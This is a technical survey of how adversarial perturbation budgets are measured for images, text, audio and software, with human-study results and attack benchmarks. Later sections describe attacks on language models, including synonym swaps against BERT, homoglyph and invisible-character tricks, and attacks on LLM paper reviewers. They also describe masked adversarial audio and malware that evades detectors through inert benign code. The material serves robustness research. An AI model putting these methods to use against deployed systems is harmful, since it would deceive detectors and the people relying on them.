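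People labelled these altered pictures less accurately than the originals, by 25% on average. Their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46% if they had labelled all the other 7,371 pictures correctly, which implies that they averaged about 64% on the 2,629 they did label. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of those 2,629 correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues classified 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers were right, or if one was right with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network. The rest mostly showed no clear object.

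So at 8/255, a small ℓ∞ norm doesn't always preserve the label, although it did on more than nine in ten test pictures if the untested ones all count as valid. The exact share is uncertain because the three people were members of the team and worked with tiny pictures, some of which the network had misclassified before the attack. AutoAttack also optimised the pictures against the network, so the 90.46% doesn't measure how well people do under an attack aimed at them. Such an attack might lower the figure.

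Gaziv and colleagues, cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found that perturbations fool people more easily if the attacked network is robust. A robust network doesn't respond to many of the faint patterns that fool an ordinary one, so the attacker has to change features that people also use. As defences improve, a fixed budget may therefore produce more pictures with the wrong label.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving invalid pictures out of the test. Their network's robust accuracy then rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%. But the list of invalid pictures comes from attacks on one network, and attacks on another network could make different pictures invalid.

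### The defence of norms

Norms have practical advantages over human judgement. Anyone who computes a norm gets the same answer, so two groups can test their networks under the same limit. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, calls norms convenient to implement and to study mathematically. Norms also make proofs possible. A guarantee such as the one for digits covers every perturbation within the limit, including those no attack has found, whereas a human study covers only the pictures people looked at.

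No simple formula could replace norms and always agree with what people see. If some distance always placed pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels, anyone with one example of each class could classify a new picture perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself. Critics can still ask for a better approximation, but they can't require a perfect one before testing.

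Some norms also preserve labels better than others. Goodfellow finds a handwritten 7 and 9 with an ℓ1 distance of 19.9, an ℓ2 distance of 3.21 and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.996. A change of 0.3 to each of the 7's 784 pixels has an ℓ1 size of about 235 and an ℓ2 size of 8.4, so under both norms the noisy 7 is further from the original than the 9 is. Under ℓ∞ the noisy 7 is much closer, at 0.3. This supports using ℓ∞ to compare digits from the collection, but it doesn't support the budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, because the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues lie between the ones in the collection.

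Another reason for choosing ℓ∞ was technical: digital devices can't register changes below a certain size. But the usual budgets are too large for this argument to apply. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the choice of ℓ∞ "reasonable but arbitrary" and notes that the number of changed pixels also matters for people.

The best defence of norm tests is that passing them is necessary for robustness, even if it isn't sufficient. A network that changes its answer after a small perturbation that leaves the label intact has made a mistake, even if it withstands other changes. The results of Bartoldson and colleagues support this use of norms. Of the 2,629 pictures on which their network failed, 1,902 were still valid, so most of the failures at 8/255 are real errors that the benchmark can still measure. Rotations and shifts need separate tests.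 *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) concludes that no single ℓp norm can explain all aspects of how people judge similarity.

The argument holds only while the budget is small enough to preserve labels. With a larger budget, a perturbation can change what the picture shows, and a network then passes the test only by ignoring the change. A smaller budget makes the test safer, but using a norm as a training target can still cause problems. Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit-recognition networks trained for ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1 were more likely than an undefended network to miss real changes of label. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attacks made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

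## Which other measures are used for images?

While ℓp norms compare images value by value, other measures compare small patches or a neural network's internal activations, or calculate how far brightness has to move to turn one image into the other. None of them is simply an improvement on ℓ2, because each counts some changes as small and others as large, and an attacker limited by that measure will use the changes it counts as small.

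### Structural similarity and PASS

The structural similarity index (SSIM) moves a small window over both pictures and compares the pixels inside it. Let μ be the average brightness in the window, σ the standard deviation, and σ_ab the covariance between window a of one picture and window b of the other. The comparison has three parts:

- luminance: l = (2μ_a·μ_b + k₁) / (μ_a² + μ_b² + k₁)
- contrast: c = (2σ_a·σ_b + k₂) / (σ_a² + σ_b² + k₂)
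- structure: s = (σ_ab + k₃) / (σ_a·σ_b + k₃)

The small constants k prevent division by zero. SSIM is the average of l·c·s over all window positions, and it equals 1 for identical pictures.

Three changes with the same ℓ2 size show how SSIM differs from a norm. Brightening a patch with an average intensity of 0.5 by 8/255 affects only the luminance term and leaves the score at about 0.998. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 lowers the score of a strongly textured patch (σ = 0.2) to about 0.988. In a flat patch, the same noise reduces the contrast term to k₂ / (σ_b² + k₂), which can be far lower. SSIM therefore penalises noise on a smooth background much more than noise in fur or grass.

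A shift still lowers SSIM, because the windows no longer line up. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, added an alignment step and called the result the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS):

PASS(x', x) = SSIM(ψ(x', x), x)

Here ψ is a homography, which can shift, rotate, scale or tilt the altered picture as a change of camera position would. A program chooses the homography that makes the two pictures correlate best, so small rotations and shifts barely affect the score, even when people can see them. Rozsa and colleagues intended this. They give the example of a face verification system, which should still correctly handle a slightly different view of a face that is noticeable but plausible. PASS measures whether x' could be another view of the same thing, which is a looser requirement than being unnoticeable.

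PASS can also miss changes in colour. *Adversarial Robustness* (2017) computes it on greyscale versions of the pictures, so a change of hue that leaves the grey values the same doesn't affect the score.

### The Hot/Cold attack

Rozsa and colleagues use PASS as a condition on the attack:

minimise d(x, x') subject to C(x') ≠ y and PASS(x', x) ≥ τ

The distance d can be 1 − PASS or an ordinary norm, and the threshold τ depends on the dataset and the network. Their attack, Hot/Cold, looks for a perturbation that moves the picture towards a chosen "hot" label t and away from its current "cold" label y:

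1. Read the logits h(x) of the original picture.
2. Build a list with |h_t| for the hot label, −h_y for the cold label and 0 for all others. If the logits are 5 for y, 3 for t and 1 for a third label, the list is (−5, 3, 0).
3. Backpropagate this list to the pixels to get a direction.
4. Move the picture further and further in that direction until its label changes, then use a binary search to find the smallest step that is enough.

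PASS is used only after these steps, to decide whether a picture counts as adversarial, although Yuan and colleagues describe Hot/Cold as replacing the ℓp distance with PASS. The sign method behind the panda pattern changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph of a goldfish to "starfish", but the PASS was too low for the picture to count. A Hot/Cold version, labelled "mud turtle", had a high enough PASS.

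Choosing a different hot label gives a different perturbation, so one handwritten digit yields up to nine. Rozsa and colleagues wanted this variety for training data. They also enlarged perturbations to 1.05 times the minimum and trained a digit network on the resulting images. Its error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.67% on ordinary digits and from 64% to 15% on a mixed set of attacked digits.

On these digits, PASS and ℓ∞ ranked two attacks in opposite orders. The sign method produced noticeably smaller ℓ∞ sizes than a variant that follows the raw gradient, but the variant produced higher PASS scores. The sign method changes the flat black background as well as the strokes, and SSIM penalises those background changes. Rozsa and colleagues call PASS more consistent with human perception than norms, but their experiments compare it only with norms, not with people's answers.

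### Distances computed by a neural network

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares what a network computes from the two pictures:

1. Run both pictures through an image classifier and record the activations, the numbers each layer produces. Every position in a layer has a list of them, one per channel.
2. Scale each list to length 1, so that only the pattern across channels matters.
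3. Divide by the square root of the layer's width times its height, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join everything into one long vector φ(x), and take the ℓ2 distance:

d(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖₂

The original version also weights the activations to fit human judgements. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, left the weights out, since the distance works well without them. They used the unweighted distance to approximate a perceptual threat model, in which the attacker may make any change that people can't perceive. Nobody can compute the set of such changes exactly, so they allow every x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε. A conspicuous patch falls outside the threat model even if it doesn't change the true label.

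Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks for this limit. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) solves a small problem at each step:

maximise g·δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

Here g is the gradient of the loss, η is the step size, and J is the Jacobian of φ, so Jδ is roughly the change in the activations. If φ(x) were simply x, this would be the usual ℓ2 step along g. With LPIPS, the step is longest in directions that raise the loss but hardly affect the activations. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) uses a penalty, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does:

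maximise loss(x') − λ · max(0, d(x, x') − ε)

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows once the picture exceeds it, and the attack adjusts λ until the picture fits.

#### The human study

Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with human judgments by showing online participants pairs of pictures and asking whether the two were the same. Each picture appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank between them. The altered pictures came from seven attacks, each with three budgets, and participants gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They answered "different" for identical pairs only 4.1% of the time.

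The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated strongly with the share of "different" answers (r = 0.94, using the AlexNet network). Even a network with random weights gave a better correlation than ℓ2. Because these are averages over many pictures, a distance that predicts which attacks people notice more often may not predict whether they will notice the change to a particular photograph.

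#### Training on perceptual attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained networks on a faster version of LPA, which they call perceptual adversarial training (PAT), and tested them against attacks absent from the training. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, with budgets chosen to make the attacks similarly noticeable. "Spatial" is an attack that bends the picture, "JPEG" changes its compressed form, and "all five" counts only pictures that survive every attack before it in the table:

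| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

PAT's advantage over ℓ2 training comes entirely from the spatial and recolouring attacks. PAT does slightly worse against the other three. It also offers little protection against LPA, the attack closest to its own training. On CIFAR-10, the best PAT network classified 27.8% of pictures correctly under four attacks, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on the worst of those attacks for each picture. But its accuracy was only 71.6% without an attack, compared with 84.0% for the other network.

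### Fooling the metric

The main objection to LPIPS is that it is the output of a neural network, so it may have the weaknesses of the classifiers it helps to test. The threat model could wrongly exclude an invisible change that alters the activations a lot, or wrongly allow an obvious change that barely alters them. PPGD makes the second error more likely because its steps favour directions in which the activations change little.

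The human study partly tests whether attacks can exploit gaps in LPIPS. It included pictures from PPGD and LPA, which could have exploited any such gap, and the correlation was still high. So at the tested budgets the metric doesn't fail badly on average. However, those attacks were designed to change a classifier's label. A harder test would hold LPIPS fixed and make the picture look as different as possible. Laidlaw and colleagues mention the MAD competition, an older method of this general kind that evaluates perceptual measures through constrained optimisation.

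The metric can also be made more robust by training its network on attacked pictures, as one would train a classifier. One form of PAT does something like this as a side effect. In the "self-bounded" form, the network under training also computes the distance, so the metric changes as the network becomes more robust. In the "externally bounded" form, a separate, fixed AlexNet computes it. Neither form was consistently better. The self-bounded network did better under all the non-perceptual attacks on ImageNet (32.5% against 25.5%) and worse on CIFAR-10 (21.9% against 27.8%). These figures measure the classifier's performance, so they don't show whether the hardened metric agrees better with people.

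Laidlaw and colleagues measured distance with the same fixed AlexNet in every evaluation. If the metric changed with the classifier, each classifier would have a different perturbation budget, and their accuracies would not be comparable.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance involves no neural network. It treats brightness as a substance and measures the least work needed to rearrange one picture into another. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, scale both pictures to a total brightness of 1 and define

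W(x, x') = the smallest possible Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ·cᵢⱼ

where Πᵢⱼ is the amount that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and cᵢⱼ is the distance between the two pixels. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its old brightness, and those arriving must add up to its new brightness.

Take a black picture with ten scattered white pixels. Each of them holds a tenth of the total brightness. Moving a white pixel to an empty neighbouring position changes one value from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1:

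| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| One white pixel moves one position | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| One white pixel moves three positions | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| All ten move one position | 1 | √20 ≈ 4.47 | 1.0 × 1 = 1.0 |

ℓ2 is the same whether the pixel moves one position or three, while the Wasserstein distance triples. Faint changes over the whole picture can have the opposite effect. If a picture of 32 by 32 pixels is white on one side and black on the other, dimming the white half by 8/255 and lightening the black half by as much stays within the usual ℓ∞ budget. But about 3% of the brightness has to travel 16 pixels on average, so the Wasserstein distance is about 0.5.

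#### The attack and its results

Wong and colleagues attack with PGD and project each step back into the Wasserstein budget. Computing even one Wasserstein distance exactly requires solving an optimisation problem, so they approximate the projection with projected Sinkhorn, which adds a term that makes the problem easy to solve by repeated rescaling. They also let brightness move only within a 5-by-5 neighbourhood in the same colour channel.

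At a budget of 0.1, equivalent to moving a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel, the attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. The accuracy of a network trained against this attack fell only from 80.7% to 76%. A network with proven robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255 fell from 66% to 61%, so some of its ℓ∞ protection seems to extend to this attack, although that network was smaller and less accurate to begin with.

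These accuracies are probably too high, because the attack was substantially weaker than it could have been. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computed the exact Wasserstein distance after projected Sinkhorn for budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, and found it much smaller than the budget allowed.

The budget is also smaller than one would expect from the usual motivation for the measure. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, provided nothing leaves the frame. That is ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1, and more than the 0.53 at which Wong and colleagues stopped searching on that dataset.

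Guarantees are harder to obtain than for ℓ∞. Many proofs start with a range of possible values for each pixel. In the picture with ten white pixels, a budget of 0.1 is enough to turn any one of them black, so the range for each white pixel already runs from black to white. Wong and colleagues conclude that proofs of this kind can't give useful guarantees here.

### Displacement, rotation and colour

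Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, measure the movement of pixels directly. Their attack, stAdv, gives each pixel of the altered picture a pair of numbers (Δu, Δv), which specify how far away in the original to look up its colour. If the position falls between pixels, the attack blends the four nearest ones. It then minimises

L_adv + τ·L_flow, where L_flow = Σ √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²)

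L_adv is a Carlini–Wagner loss for the chosen label, and the sum runs over every pixel p and each of its neighbours q. The measure depends only on differences between neighbouring displacements, so it is lower for smooth distortions than for abrupt ones. Moving the whole picture by ten pixels gives a value of 0, because every pixel has the same displacement. Moving one interior pixel by one position while the rest stay still gives 8, because its displacement differs from those of its four neighbours and the sum counts each pair twice.

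On CIFAR-10, stAdv succeeded in 99.56% of attempts against one undefended network and 98.84% against another. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), people in the study by Xiao and colleagues judged stAdv's bent pictures more similar to the originals than those made by FGSM or Carlini–Wagner.

A threat model for rotations and shifts limits the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift to set ranges, so it needs no measure of distance between pictures. The attacker may use any combination within those ranges. With only three numbers to choose, the attacker can try a grid of combinations and needs no gradient. A grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts has 775 pictures. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack by Engstrom and colleagues as a brute-force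 search of this kind.

Colour distances compare pixels in the same positions, as the ℓ2 norm does, but measure their differences in another way. The ℓ2 norm treats equal steps in red, green and blue as equal, although people don't see them as equal. Zhao and colleagues, cited by Kang and colleagues, instead use a perceptual colour distance to bring the measured size of a perturbation closer to what people see. Athalye and colleagues did something similar for the 3D-printed turtle. With such a distance, the attacker can make larger changes to colours where people are less sensitive.

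Training on colour changes alone gives very narrow protection. In Laidlaw and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a network trained against recolouring kept 69.3% accuracy under that attack and at most 0.2% under any other attack tested.

### ImageNet-UA

The benchmark ImageNet-UA tests networks against attacks they haven't trained on. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, expanded it for a later edition of the paper by Kang and colleagues. They offer nineteen attacks, all built in the same way. A program A alters the picture according to a list of settings z, and PGD searches for the most damaging settings:

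maximise J(A(x, z), y) subject to ‖z‖ₚ ≤ ε

So an ℓp norm still sets the limit, but on the settings instead of the pixels. For the Snow attack, z controls the brightness of individual snowflakes. The main score uses eight attacks:

- Wood overlays wavy rings, like the grain of timber.
- Glitch greys out the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels in each.
- JPEG perturbs the picture in its compressed form.
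- Gabor covers it with patterned noise.
- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons.
- Pixel makes blocks of the picture coarser.
- Elastic bends it, in a version of stAdv adapted to larger pictures.
- Snow adds snowflakes.

Because ε means something different for each attack, Kaufmann and colleagues set three strengths for each and mainly report the middle one, after a human study to check that it preserves what the picture shows. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks. The last column of the table gives the lowest accuracy under any one of them:

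| Network and training | No attack | ℓ∞, 4/255 | UA2 | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 (5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ (4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

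Training against ℓp attacks also helps with other changes, raising ResNet-50's score from 1.6% to 10.0% or 13.9%. But it isn't necessary, since DINOv2, a large network that learned from a huge collection of unlabelled pictures, has the best score without any adversarial training, even though the ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt does far better under ℓ∞ attacks. Averages also make all these networks look more robust than they are. That ConvNeXt classifies at most 2.5% of pictures correctly under all eight attacks, and DINOv2 at most 14.2%.

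Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than ℓ∞ training. For the two ResNet-50 networks, however, the whole difference comes from the JPEG attack, under which the ℓ2 network scores 39.7% and the ℓ∞ network 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, they score 10.2% and 10.4%. In the table from Laidlaw and colleagues, the ℓ2 network is also far ahead under the JPEG attack, but it is well ahead under the spatial attack too.

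Training against larger ℓ∞ perturbations can even reduce robustness to other attacks. In the earlier edition, Kang and colleagues divided the result for each of six attacks by that of a network trained on the same attack, then averaged them, so their scores are not comparable with UA2. Raising the training budget from 4 to 32 on a 0–255 scale increased the score under ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average over the six other attacks from 42.3 to 31.8.

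PAT also does better than ℓp training here, but by less than in the tests of Laidlaw and colleagues. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, PAT scored 26.2% and the best ℓp-trained network scored 22.6%. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's higher-level features raised PAT's score to 29.5%. PixMix is a method that augments the training images. On the CIFAR-10 version, adding it to ℓ∞ training at 4/255 raised the score from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy without an attack from 89.3% to 91.4%.

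## How is a small change defined for text, sound and software?

The image measures all assume that an attacker can change any part of the input slightly. A pixel value can change from 120 to 121, but a word such as "film" has no next value. A sound recording consists of numbers, but whether people hear a change depends on its frequency and on the other sounds around it. Changing a single byte of a program can stop it from running.

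Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write one condition for every medium, ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ εᵢ, but say that "+ δ" has to be defined separately for each. For text it can mean replacing tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, or altering their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. ℓ0 can count replaced tokens, but ℓ∞ has no obvious meaning when "movie" replaces "film". A change to an embedding has a norm, but the altered embedding may not correspond to any word an attacker could type. The condition comes from research on images, which still dominates. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve pictures or video and nine involve sound.

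### Measures for text

Researchers use several measures for text. Edit distance is the smallest number of characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The share of words changed is a coarser count. Grammaticality is usually the number of errors that a grammar checker finds. The effect of different single-word edits on "The film is now worth seeing" shows what these measures miss:

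| New version | Edit distance | Words changed | Grammatical? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film is not worth seeing | 1 | 17% | Yes | Reversed |
| The film are now worth seeing | 3 | 17% | No | Same |
| The movie is now worth seeing | 5 | 17% | Yes | Same |

The smallest edit reverses the meaning, so a model that labels reviews as positive or negative should change its answer after that edit.

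Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning. A model turns each word or sentence into a vector, and the similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = u·v / (‖u‖₂ · ‖v‖₂)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, but words with opposite meanings can also score as similar. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns that BERTScore, a common measure that compares texts through their embeddings, could rate two texts as similar even when an adjective in one has been replaced with its antonym. Some attacks therefore use word embeddings adjusted to push synonyms together and antonyms apart.

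### Stricter limits and attack success

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the limits on text attacks into four kinds: preserved meaning, grammaticality, overlap between the characters of the original and altered texts, and non-suspicion, which requires that the text look unmodified. An attacker may not need to meet all four. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, but a pirated book can be visibly altered. Preserving the meaning doesn't always preserve the correct label. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

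Morris and colleagues tested two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. People rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers require. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's than in the originals. People told TextFooler's altered sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

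The researchers then used human ratings to set stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole passages, and rejected changes that added grammatical errors. They kept TextFooler's search method and attacked versions of the language model BERT trained for each task:

| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5), old limits | New limits | Attack success, old limits | New limits |
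|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (same task) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the fall in attack success came from the stricter word-similarity threshold. When Morris and colleagues removed that threshold and kept the other limits, success rose to between 52.9% and 87.1%. Removing the grammar check raised it by less than two points. So the original attack succeeded largely by using words that weren't close synonyms. Despite the low success rates, BERT may still be vulnerable to changes that keep the meaning, because the attack only swaps single words and a strict similarity threshold can also reject good paraphrases.

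These thresholds work like the budget ε for images, and comparing attacks that use different thresholds is just as misleading. Earlier papers had reported higher success for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack. Under the same thresholds, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose thresholds and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. But it needed more than 40 times as many queries to the model.

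Recent papers use much the same measures. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) still limits edits by similarity of meaning and grammar. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacks language models that review scientific papers, reports the share of characters changed and the BERTScore. Word replacements changed about 7% to 14% of the text and kept the BERTScore above 0.98. An attack that rewrote the style changed over 130%, which can happen when a rewrite is longer than the original, and had a BERTScore of 0.8558. *From Insight to Exploit* instead uses similarity scores from a language model, so the measure depends on another model's output.

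### Identical on the screen, different in the file

Different sequences of text can look identical on a screen. Morris and colleagues say that two different sequences are never entirely indistinguishable, which is true only of stored text. The Latin "e" and the Cyrillic "е", for example, have different codes but usually look the same. If an attacker replaces one Latin "e" with the Cyrillic letter in "The film is now worth seeing", the edit distance is 1, but a reader sees no change.

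*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) describes an attack of this kind by Boucher and colleagues. It uses lookalike characters (homoglyphs), invisible characters, and control characters that delete text or reverse its direction on the screen. These cause the model to split words into the wrong tokens or treat them as unknown. The attack searches with differential evolution, as the one-pixel attack does, and its budget is the number of changes.

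Whether two characters look the same can depend on the font. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which tests language models on program code, therefore uses only pairs that the Unicode standard intends to look identical, and excludes pairs that people just confuse. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) notes that some supposed lookalikes of "7" look quite different from it, and that popular language models recognise many homoglyphs and restore the original character.

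### Loudness relative to the recording

A digital recording is a list of samples, often 16,000 per second, so an attacker can add δ to it as to a picture. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, measure δ by its loudest sample relative to the loudest sample of the recording, in decibels (dB):

dBₓ(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(‖δ‖∞ / ‖x‖∞)

This measure is a relative ℓ∞ norm on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB, the largest change is a tenth of the recording's peak, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth.

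Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of speech and chose ten false transcriptions for each. Their attack made the speech recogniser DeepSpeech produce the exact false transcription every time, with an average δ of −31 dB, or about 2.8% of the peak. The 95% interval ran from −15 dB (18%) to −45 dB (0.6%). They concede that the measure may not be perfect but expect a small enough perturbation to be imperceptible. But the measure ignores when the perturbation occurs, so a steady hiss gets the same value in continuous speech as in a recording with one loud word and a long silence, where it is much easier to hear.

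Many papers on sound use the signal-to-noise ratio, which *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) defines as 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), where x is the recording and δ is the perturbation. A higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) holds the ratio at 20 dB, where δ has a hundredth of the recording's energy. *TransferBreaker* (2026) uses a stricter 27 dB, where δ has about one five-hundredth of the recording's energy, and adds measures of speech intelligibility and quality. Its altered recordings scored 0.97 out of 1 for intelligibility but only 3.0 out of a maximum of 4.5 for quality, mainly because of faint noise in the pauses between words.

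Neither formula suits an attack that synthesises the speech again, because the samples may no longer line up even if the two recordings sound alike. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) instead compares spectrograms, which show the energy at each frequency over time, and reports a correlation of 0.9733 for one example. This correlation measures similarity in the broad structure of the sound, so listeners might still notice the change.

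### The masking threshold

A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) used a model of this effect, like those in MP3 compression, to hide perturbations. Qin, Carlini and colleagues used the same effect in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). They split the recording into short overlapping windows, calculated the energy at each frequency k, and found the peaks that mask other sounds. From these peaks they calculated a masking threshold θ(k), below which listeners should not hear an added sound.

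*Disappeared Command* (2022) gives the threshold as

θ(k) = 10 · log₁₀(10^(Q(k)/10) + Σⱼ 10^(Tⱼ(k)/10))

Q(k) is the quietest audible level in silence, and Tⱼ(k) is the threshold due to masking sound j. If Q is 20 dB and two nearby sounds each contribute a threshold of 40 dB, the combined threshold is about 43 dB, so a 42 dB perturbation is inaudible. At another frequency with the same Q and no masking sound, the threshold is 20 dB, so a 30 dB perturbation is audible.

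Qin and colleagues first find a small perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit that produces the transcription they want. They then drop the limit and minimise

J(x + δ, t) + α · average over k of max(0, p(k) − θ(k))

where p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k. The second term penalises only the part above the threshold. The attack raises the weight α while it succeeds and lowers it when it fails. It produced the chosen sentence for all 1,000 recordings.

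They recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed control questions, and compared the results with Carlini and Wagner's attack:

| Listeners' answer | Unaltered | Masking attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| This recording contains noise | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| The original sounds more natural than the altered version | – | 66% | 82% |
| The recording is identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

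When people heard one recording alone, the masking attack did not differ significantly from clean audio. When they could hear both versions, they preferred the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so the perturbation was not imperceptible under this stricter test. The result for the older attack also shows that a perturbation averaging a few percent of the peak can be easy to hear.

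The masked perturbations failed completely in simulated rooms with echoes. A version designed to survive the echoes succeeded about half the time, but 83% of listeners heard noise in it, compared with 6% for clean recordings in the same test.

### Programs that must still run

A malware detector typically converts a program into a list of features. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, records whether an app contains each of many items, such as permissions and web addresses. It is easy to calculate which entries an attacker should change, but much harder to build a working app that has the new list. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore define the attack on the program z itself. The attacker applies a sequence of transformations T to get z' = T(z), under four constraints:

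- Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code without removing any.
- Preserved semantics: z and z' give the same results in a chosen set of tests. In general, no procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically.
- Plausibility: a person who inspects z' would accept it as an ordinary program.
- Robustness to preprocessing: routine steps such as removing unused code leave z' unchanged.

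For images, a single norm limit usually has to ensure both that the picture still shows the same thing and that nobody notices the change. For software, keeping the app working and keeping the change unnoticed are separate requirements, because a modified app can work perfectly but look suspicious, or look normal but crash.

Meeting the constraints also changes features that the attacker didn't intend to change. If x is the original feature list and δ the intended change, the new list is x + δ + η, where η contains the side effects. For example, an added function call needs valid parameters and may require other code.

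Pierazzi and colleagues tested the definition with an attack that copies pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. Each piece sits behind a condition that is always false, though an analysis program can't easily detect this, so the new code never runs. Every app that their copying tool processed without an error evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version, Sec-SVM. The attack usually took under 100 seconds per app.

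Sec-SVM forces an attacker to change more features, over 50 on average. An earlier attack allowed only 20, and under that limit Sec-SVM would look hard to evade. But adding more harmless code takes the attacker little effort, so Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring changes by ℓp size overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) likewise rejects the assumption that malware perturbations are small. Its guarantee is that no program change in a defined set lowers the detector's score below the alarm threshold.

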